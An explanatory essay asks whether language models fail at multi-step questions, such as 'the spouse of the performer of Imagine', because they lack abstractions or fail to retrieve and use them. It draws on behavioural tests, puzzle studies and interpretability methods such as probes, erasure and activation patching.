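# Do language models fail at multi-step reasoning because they lack abstractions or because they do not use them?

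## What does it mean for a model to have an abstraction and fail to use it?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that predict how a text continues. They correctly answer a huge range of factual questions but still fail on some questions that only require combining two of those facts. One common explanation is that the model lacks a concept the question needs. Another is that the model encodes the concept internally but still answers incorrectly. The difference matters in practice because more training data might teach a model a concept it lacks but do little to make it use one it already has.

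Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, gave six models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The correct continuation is "Yoko Ono", because John Lennon performed the song and she married him. Lennon's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the obvious way to find the answer is to identify him first. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because it needs two facts in sequence, and they call Lennon the bridge entity.

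### How a model gets from a prompt to an answer

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how a language model processes a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model splits text into tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers. At this point the list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about money or rivers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest models that Biran and colleagues studied and 80 in the largest. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text shift the list for "bank" towards the riverside meaning. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron, then reworks each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

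After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts another pass.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that govern what each layer does. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the hidden states change with every text. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a learned pattern is stored in the weights but becomes visible only in the activity that a particular input causes. So a model can have learned something that it does not use when it processes a particular question.

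The number of layers is also constant, which limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out in one pass. To produce "Yoko" directly after "is", the model has to find Lennon, and then his wife, within a single pass. If it can first write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is in the text and available to the first layer in every later pass. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call reasoning without written steps implicit reasoning and reasoning with written steps explicit reasoning, which is also commonly called chain of thought.

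Models can answer some two-step questions without writing out their reasoning, but they often fail. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports a test in which models had to answer immediately. One sample question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

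### What counts as an abstraction

An abstraction is an internal representation of something general, such as an entity, a relation or a rule, that stays the same across different wordings and examples. For example, a text may refer to the entity John Lennon by name, as the performer of Imagine, or as Paul McCartney's songwriting partner, and these phrases share almost no tokens. The model has an abstraction of Lennon if they all produce the same pattern in its hidden states, rather than each phrase only making certain next words more likely.

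There is good evidence that models contain such patterns. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. It became active for the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in images, and it was most active only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Changing the pattern changed the output, so the pattern did more than accompany talk of the bridge.

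A relation, such as "spouse of", connects one entity to another. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats relations as functions, which gives a compact way to write the running example:

performer(Imagine) = John Lennon

spouse(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono

spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono

The last line composes the two functions, so the output of one lookup becomes the input of the next. Models may not work this way. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that a model might instead encode "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and go from the song to Ono without using Lennon as an intermediate step.

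A rule is even more general, because it doesn't refer to particular people or things. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) test the rule that if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Dan, then Amy is in front of Dan. The same rule applies in all their problems, which range from 4 names to 1,024.

### Three ways to miss Yoko Ono

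Suppose a model completes the Imagine prompt with "Linda McCartney". The error could have come about in three ways.

The abstraction may be *not learned*, meaning that training never linked the song to Lennon, or Lennon to Ono. That is unlikely for people this famous, but it would be the natural first guess if the question were about a local band and its drummer's husband.

A model may have learned an abstraction but *not formed* it on this question. The model completes "The performer of Imagine is" correctly, so the link is in the weights, but no hidden state represents Lennon when it processes the longer prompt. The wording may have failed to trigger the lookup, or the word "spouse" may have shifted the processing towards some well-known couple. Recall failures are common, at least for single facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyses 4 million responses from 13 models and sorts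 facts by whether a model encodes them and how readily it can recall them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested. Many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures of recall, especially for obscure facts and for questions that ran in the reverse direction. Because the method uses only the models' answers, it can show that a model encodes a fact but fails to recall it, but it can't show where in the processing the failure occurred.

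A model may also form an abstraction and not use it. In the "Imagine" example, the hidden states may represent Lennon even though the answer is wrong. Biran and colleagues tested for this with questions where a model got each of the two facts right separately but got the combined question wrong. They tried to decode the bridge entity (Lennon, in the example) from the hidden states at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine"). They succeeded in 41% to 78% of these failures, depending on the model. The models were LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia, all of which are old and open-weight. In the remaining failures, either the bridge entity never formed or the decoding method missed it.

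The usual question, whether a model lacks an abstraction or has it and doesn't use it, leaves out a third case, in which the model has learned the abstraction but doesn't retrieve it on a given prompt. A model that can name the performer of "Imagine" has learned that fact, but it may not have retrieved Lennon's name on the multi-step prompt it failed. Pan and colleagues report a study of failed multi-step questions that traced errors to improper "generation or utilization" of intermediate results, which distinguishes producing a result from using it.

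### The missing piece may be an operation

The missing abstraction could be an operation rather than a representation of a particular thing. A model could represent Lennon well but lack the step that takes a person and returns their spouse, or the more general step of using the result of one lookup as the input to another.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a possible case of a model failing to use an abstraction it has. The test gives a model three people's birth years and three statements that somebody else was born in the same year as one of them, then asks for a birth year that requires following one of these links. Everything needed is in seven short sentences, so a failure can't come from missing world knowledge. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Among models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on as many as a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers did better, at about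 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. "Birth year" and "same year" are ordinary concepts, so the extra step looks like the problem, though we can't tell from scores alone whether training never produced that step or this prompt failed to trigger it. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions suggests that language models don't all share the difficulty to the same degree.

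A model can also seem to lack an abstraction that it has, as the reversal curse shows. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe models that can name a celebrity's parent but, given the parent, cannot name the celebrity. The same models reverse such facts without difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. They can therefore use the relation in both directions, and the failure comes from how training stored the facts.

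A model can have an operation in some layers and lack it in others. Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity, here John Lennon, tends to emerge in early layers and that the second lookup happens later. They attribute many failures to Lennon becoming available too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the knowledge needed to find his spouse. On this account, the model has learned the "spouse" relation, since it can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", but the relation is missing from the later layers, where this question requires it.

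### Deployable and inert representations

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) distinguish forming a representation from using it. A representation is *deployable* for a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise it is *inert*, even if a researcher can decode it from the hidden states. It is *flexibly deployable* if it also plays a causal role in contexts different from the one that produced it.

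In the running example, the model's representation of Lennon is deployable if replacing it with the one for Paul McCartney would move the answer towards one of McCartney's spouses. If the swap makes no difference, the representation is inert. To count as flexible, a representation formed while the model processed a paragraph about the song would also have to help with a task later in the text that looks unrelated but depends on who performed the song.

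"Deployable" and "inert" describe a representation relative to a task, so the same representation can be deployable for one question and inert for the next. A deployable representation also doesn't guarantee a right answer. Pan and colleagues describe two-hop errors in which the bridge entity is too prominent in the upper layers and outweighs the correct final answer. A model with this fault might complete the Imagine prompt with "John Lennon". The representation of Lennon is not inert in that case, but it hasn't had the effect needed to answer the question, so these errors still count as "not used".

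### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to machines. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb, but a monolingual English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. "Not learned" corresponds to missing competence, while "not formed" and "not used" are both failures of performance. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects to applying the distinction to current models, because people cope better with convoluted sentences when they have more time and working memory, and there is no reason to expect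 the same of these models. The objection looks weaker for factual recall, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found facts that models could recall only with extra computation before the answer.

### What each diagnosis predicts

The three diagnoses matter because they lead to different expectations about what would help. If nothing in the weights connects Imagine with Lennon, new learning should help, such as further training on text that states the connection, but rephrasing the question should not, unless the new wording reveals the connection.

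If the model has the connection but did not recall Lennon, a prompt with better cues should be enough to correct its answer. "The spouse of the performer of the 1971 song Imagine" adds no information about Lennon's marriage, so if this wording turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model had already learned what it needed.

If the model represented Lennon but didn't use that representation, the remedy is to get the information to a part of the network that can use it. Biran and colleagues tried this by taking a hidden state from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier layer of the same prompt, which gives the model another chance to complete the remaining steps. In 32% to 66% of previously failed cases, depending on the model and which token's hidden state they moved, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is strong evidence that the model already had much of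 what it needed. But these percentages don't measure how many errors a practical fix would remove, because they count an error as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and nobody knows in advance which pair to choose.

When a single remedy works, it is hard to tell why the model had failed, because the same remedy can fix more than one problem. If the model writes "John Lennon" before answering, the name serves as a cue, but it also re-enters the network at the first layer, which gives the information a new route through the network. Further training could add a missing fact or teach the network to pass along a fact it already had. Finding that one kind of help works on a question where another fails is more informative.

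### Why a wrong answer settles nothing by itself

The answer "Linda McCartney" is compatible with all three diagnoses, and with some that have nothing to do with abstractions. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists the stages between a prompt and a reply, any of which may introduce an error: splitting the text into tokens, computing hidden states, scoring the vocabulary, selecting a token and feeding it back in. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the word "strawberry", which may reach a model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". A model given these tokens doesn't receive the letters individually, so miscounting them is weak evidence that it can't count.

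Most research identifies reasoning failures from a model's output. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a reasoning failure by how far a response departs from coherence, relevance or factual correctness. This definition works well for collecting failures but does not identify their internal causes. Jiang and Zhai ask whether a model represents the problem incorrectly or represents it correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion, but they state that even their carefully matched tests cannot determine at which of these stages a failure occurs.

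Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may reach them without using the relevant abstraction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of Maha, who could find her way by following a rule about right turns without knowing the city. A blocked street would reveal that she didn't know it. Similarly, a model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" because her name and the song's title often appear together in text. Biran and colleagues therefore also tested theприompts "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is", and excluded every question that a model could still answer from such a shortened prompt.

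## What can a model's answers alone reveal about the cause of a failure?

Outside researchers can usually see only a leading model's text output, not its hidden states. A single wrong answer reveals little about its cause, but well-chosen related questions can rule out some explanations. When a model fails to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a researcher can ask for each fact separately, check whether the model's correct answers to similar questions come from guessing, and then supply whatever might be missing and ask again.

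### Asking for each fact separately

Press and colleagues tried this in 2022 with GPT-3 models and two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often got a two-hop question wrong even though they correctly answered separate questions about each of the two facts behind it. Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single facts right.

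Suppose a model faces 1,000 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 800 of them. It answers 480 of those 800 correctly. The gap is:

(800 − 480) / 800 = 40%

The calculation leaves out the other 200 questions because a missing fact could explain an error on any of them. Missing facts can't explain the 320 errors that remain, so the model may lack the operation of chaining two lookups, or it may not have formed or used the bridge entity.

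The gap has persisted in newer models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks, including giving the birth year of a book's author. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion weights. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, had a gap of 18%. Across a wider set of tasks, how often the Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights knew the single facts was uncorrelated with how often it could combine them.

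A wrong answer can sometimes indicate why a model failed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes three models with 1 to 2 billion weights that could recall nearly every fact in 20 two-hop chains but combined the two facts correctly in only 11 or 12. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge entity, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

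### Removing shortcuts

Some of the 480 correct answers may not come from combining facts, which would make the gap less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also a good guess for any question about host countries. To detect such guesses, they use shortened prompts, as Biran and colleagues did, first replacing her name with "the person" and then also deleting the mention of a birth.

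In the invented example, suppose the model still answers 120 of the 480 questions correctly after the deletion. Discarding these leaves 680 questions, 360 of them answered correctly, and raises the gap from 40% to 47%. This filter can only raise the gap, because it removes only correct answers. The model may have combined the facts properly in some of those cases.

A test that deletes the name also misses a second kind of shortcut, in which the name alone prompts the answer. Johansson's name may do this because it often appears near "United States". Yang and colleagues therefore searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. When they ran a similar check on the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues, 85% were open to this shortcut. Models scored about three times as high on a comparable test without these precautions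 as on theirs.

On the filtered questions, GPT-4o combined facts that it knew in only 7.6% of cases when it had to answer directly. Its success rate was 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but 5.7% when it was a year, and about 96% of the questions used a year. A model that couldn't chain two lookups at all wouldn't score 84.5% on any group of filtered questions, so the failure with years must have a more specific cause.

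### Supplying the missing piece

The next step is to supply what the model might lack, which for a two-hop question is most obviously the bridge entity. A good way to do this is to keep the original question and add a sentence saying that Lennon performed Imagine, since asking "The spouse of John Lennon is" would only repeat the check on the second fact. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes a version with three prompts. The model answers the first sub-question, then the second with that answer filled in, and finally the full question with both sub-questions and their answers included in the prompt. A variant fills in the correct answers instead of the model's own.

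If the model now succeeds, it can use Lennon's name when the name is in the text, so it originally failed either to produce the name or to pass it to the next step. Models can also supply the missing information themselves by writing out their reasoning. When GPT-4o did this, its success rate on Yang and colleagues' questions rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, so almost none of its original failures came from missing knowledge.

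A test is harder to interpret when the model still fails after being given the added piece. The piece may have been the wrong one, the model may have been unable to use it, or the task may have been difficult for some other reason. A dispute over puzzles shows how hard it is to choose among these explanations.

### When the algorithm doesn't help

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the puzzle takes 31 moves with five disks and 255 with eight. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models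 began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to near zero beyond that. The researchers then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the study had measured limits on output rather than on reasoning. At about ten tokens a move, the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks wouldn't fit into the 64,000 tokens that the models could write, and some models stopped early with a note that this was to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, the versions with six or more pairs of travellers had no solution, so every model was bound to fail. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded,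 though Lawsen ran few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they stood by their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. Most models failed even at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. One objection was that supplying the Hanoi algorithm adds nothing because models have already memorised it. In response, they supplied the algorithm for a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap sides, and it didn't help there either.

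Much of this evidence fits a model that has learned the algorithm but occasionally slips when carrying it out. Suppose each move is right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the solution. The chance of success is then 73% with five disks (0.99³¹) but 8% with eight (0.99²⁵⁵), so accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of ability. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy on a version of the puzzle with relabelled disks fell as it would if small random errors accumulated.

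The slips are not always random, though. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy and had them produce one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt. In Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. Voting over repeated attempts didn't help, because the models kept making the same mistake. Having the model predict eight moves ahead instead of one did help on these moves. So the models could sometimes work out a move that they missed in isolation, which is evidence that they weren't missing a rule.

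Current models' performance is less clear. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching, but the 99% example shows that small errors can also cause one.

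In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the Apple results to a training quirk in obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he gives no new puzzle scores. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University replies that newer models can follow more steps but have probably not learned the underlying algorithms in most cases. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so failures at eight disks in 2025 are a poor guide to how much reasoning a current model can sustain.

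### One rule in many wordings

Researchers can also narrow down the cause by changing the size and wording of a problem while keeping the required rule the same. Jiang and Zhai gave models a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. They made a second version of each problem, with the same answer, by reshuffling the list and rewording some statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy".

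Six models answered 200 such pairs at each of nine sizes, from 4 to 1,024 names, with little or no reasoning beforehand. Guessing would score 50% on either version. The table gives averages over all sizes.

| Model | Original version | Reworded version | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% |
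| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% |

GPT-5-mini got one version right and the other wrong on about a third of the pairs, even though its scores on the two versions differ by only 2 points. Song and colleagues classify such unstable success as a different kind of reasoning failure from inability, and a single accuracy figure would not show it.

Wording also affected accuracy. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. The rule hadn't changed, so a bias towards "yes" explains many of these errors better than a missing rule does.

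Jiang and Zhai also tried stating the rule in the prompt. They invented two directions, "vorpward" and "morpward", and said that one was the reverse of the other. Accuracy on the reworded version was 54.6%, barely better than guessing. Unfamiliar words can't be the whole problem, because Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with the invented comparison "more zorbic than".

Written reasoning removed most of the errors. GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original version without it and 99.9% at the highest reasoning effort, where its answers to the original and reworded versions agreed 99.4% of the time. It evidently already had the rule but often failed to apply it when it had to answer at once. On problems with 2,048 names, it still scored only 65.0% on the reworded version at the highest effort, compared with 94.0% on the original. Jiang and Zhai reworded these problems in a different pattern, so length may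 not be the only cause.

They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on other relations and then tested it on "in front of" and "behind". With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, it reached 100% on the relations in its training data but stayed near 55% on the new one. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its own answers were correct and consistent, raised its score on the new relation from 55.6% to 81.2%. The two methods used different data, so this is not a fair comparison. Even after reinforcement learning, the model's answers to the two versions agreed less often than chance on lines of 256 names or more.

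None of these scores measures only the ability to chain many statements together. The person at the front of the line is never behind anyone, so one statement about that person is enough to answer the question. A model could fail because it missed or misread that statement.

### Formats that hide an ability

A test can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) call these difficulties task demands in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. The term comes from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it.

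Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding formats on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. One problem asked for the price of a coat, given that a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding format, the model had to write the answer. In the easier one, they checked whether it gave a higher probability to the correct answer, $1.50, than to the tempting one, $3. For grammar, the demanding format was to ask the model which of two sentences was correct, and the easier one was to compare the probabilities it gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

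Models generally did better in the easier formats. In three of the four areas tested, the advantage was significantly larger for smaller models; problems like the one about the coat were the exception. Some of the advantage may come from guessing, since choosing randomly between two answers scores 50% on average. But Hu and Frank found the same pattern when they measured the probability of the correct next word, which guessing does not affect. OLMo 7B also showed abilities earlier in training when it was tested in the easier formats.

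A small model that can't write the right answer may have learned more than we would infer from its score. Stronger models can have a similar problem. Lawsen found that models which failed to list every move of the Tower of Hanoi could write a program to do it.

### Two failures that look the same

Suppose that in these checks on the Imagine question, the model names Lennon as the performer and Ono as his wife, can't answer the shortened prompts, and gets the full question right once the prompt states that Lennon performed the song. Missing facts then probably didn't cause the original error. But the model may have failed to form a representation of Lennon, or it may have formed one that the second lookup didn't use. As with written reasoning, putting Lennon's name in the text could fix either problem.

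The answer "Denmark" to a question about the capital of Hamlet's country is a partial exception, because the model must have found the bridge entity to write it. The answer "Linda McCartney" doesn't show whether the model found the bridge entity, Lennon, because it could have given that answer either way.

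## What do probes and interventions each show?

Researchers have to look at a model's hidden states to find out whether it had identified Lennon before answering "Linda McCartney". They can train a separate program, called a probe, to read Lennon's identity from those states, which tests whether the information is present. They can also intervene on the states to test whether changing that information changes the answer. Both methods need access to a model's internals, so most of the experiments below used open models with 14 billion weights or fewer.

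### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the performer when it reads the title of a song. They collect prompts about many songs by ten performers and label each prompt with the performer's name. They run the model on every prompt and save one layer's hidden state at the last token of the title. Then they set some of the songs aside and train the probe on the rest.

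A linear probe gives each performer a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state:

score of performer k = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the hidden state, wₖ is a list of weights for performer k, and bₖ is a constant. The performer with the highest score is the probe's guess. Training adjusts only wₖ and bₖ, so the language model doesn't change.

The researchers then measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct guesses on the songs they set aside. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time if the ten performers were equally common. If the probe is right on 90% of the held-out songs, the hidden states for songs by the same performer must have something in common, so the performer is decodable at that layer. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer to see where the information appears.

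### Checking the probe against random labels

High accuracy might say more about the probe than about the model, because a flexible probe with enough examples can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define:

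selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes scored about the same on parts of speech, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well.

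A good control preserves any shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy them into a run without written reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state came. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. On a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the real probes for LLaMA 3.1 8B still beat this control by an average of 0.284. The average lead for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.263.

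According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether a probe used the relevant structure or something spurious. It doesn't show that the property is absent. The control score, which is the probe's score on random labels, is also open to interpretation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted a language model scored 74.48% on random labels, so the researchers questioned whether such a score always comes from the probe alone.

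### Reading hidden states without a probe

The logit lens converts the hidden states of earlier layers into token scores the same way the model converts its final one, so it needs no training. If "Lennon" scores highly at a middle layer on the Imagine prompt, the bridge entity is visible there. If it doesn't, the layer may still store the entity in a different format from the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

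*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to generate descriptions of its own hidden states. The method copies a hidden state into another prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", in place of the state for X, and the model continues the text. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", states from early layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, later ones produced descriptions of the Great Depression, and still later ones produced descriptions of Alexander. The layers after the copied state can add information, so if a state from the Imagine prompt leads the model to mention Yoko Ono, the state itself may have contained only Lennon.

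### When the probe works out the answer

A hidden state may contain the information needed to compute an answer but not the answer itself, and a probe might learn to do the computation itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had to rule this out for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They used 800 additions of three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, half of which the model got wrong. They trained probes on the hidden states at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct sum.

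In the last few layers, the best probes were right more than 90% of the time. A probe that only decoded the model's answer would have been right about half the time. So either the model had encoded the correct digit, even on questions it got wrong, or the probes had decoded the two numbers and added them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by checking where the two numbers become readable. Probes at layer 5 recovered the numbers' individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum succeeded only in much deeper layers. If the probes were adding, they should have succeeded at layer 5, where both numbers were available. This is good evidence that the probes were not adding, but it isn't conclusive, because later layers might hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably sharpen partial,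 noisy information about the sum.

The same study shows that a probe can miss information if it assumes the wrong shape for the model's representation. One probe treated the digits as points along a straight line and did poorly at every layer. But Gemma arranges them roughly in a circle, and a probe that measured the angle around this circle did about as well as a small neural network.

### When the probe reads something else

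A probe can also score well by detecting something that happens to accompany the property of interest. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction, induction (generalising from observations) and abduction (finding the best explanation), using 250 questions of each type from three existing benchmarks. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

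But each type came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout. For example, the abduction questions offered two answers, while the others offered four. Sahoo and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

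The paper concludes that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks, but the experiment can't establish this. Each reasoning type in the dataset comes from its own benchmark, so subtracting everything the benchmark predicts also subtracts everything the reasoning type predicts, whether or not the model represents reasoning type. The experiment does show that the original 100% result is no evidence for separate reasoning modes. A better test would ask all three types of question about the same subjects in the same layout.

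*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured how much the choice of training data affects probes. The probes predicted whether the writer of a restaurant review liked the service. In one set of training reviews, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed in their opinion of the food but not of the service. For the most accurate probes on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the opinion of the food moved the service score by 46% to 89% of the gap between good and bad service. Accuracy did not reveal this problem, because these probes all scored within 0.01 of the best. When food and service opinions were unrelated in the training reviews, the shift fell to between 2% and 28%.

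### Erasing a direction

Passing these checks doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions in the hidden state, so accuracy doesn't show which of these directions, if any, the model uses. Researchers have to change the hidden state to find out.

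One way is to erase the directions that the probe reads. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new hidden state is:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

VVᵀh is the projection of h onto those directions, the part of h that lies along them. For example, if h = (3, 4), erasing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4).

If erasing the directions a probe uses harms the model's answers much more than erasing the same number of random directions, the answers depend on some information in the erased directions. That information may not be the property the probe detects, because the same directions can also carry other information.

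If the answers don't change, the model can give the same answers to those questions without those directions at that layer. It may still get the same information from elsewhere, or have already used it in an earlier layer. The result may also depend on which questions the researchers chose. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes changes to hidden states that have no visible effect in some contexts but alter behaviour in others.

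### Copying a state from another run

Erasure tests whether a model needs certain information, while activation patching tests whether a particular state is enough to change the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with two landmarks. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save part of its internal activity, such as a hidden state. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the corresponding state with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved state carries something that affects which location the model gives.

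Researchers could swap Lennon for McCartney by copying a whole hidden state from the same prompt about one of McCartney's songs. But that state also contains much other information, so a changed answer wouldn't show that the representation of the performer caused the change.

Researchers can narrow the test by copying only the part that lies along one direction v, from a run A into a run B:

new h_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

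Copying only the component along one direction can mislead in a different way. For example, a hidden state might have two numbers. Later layers ignore the first, while the second can change the answer but is 0 on both prompts. If the states are h_A = (2, 0) and h_B = (0, 0), copying the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from h_A into h_B gives (1, 1). The answer changes because the second number is now 1, a value neither prompt produced. Copying the whole state would have given (2, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

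An intervention can succeed by activating a pathway from the hidden state to the answer that the model doesn't normally use on the same prompts. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway, and they found it in real language models, including on factual recall.

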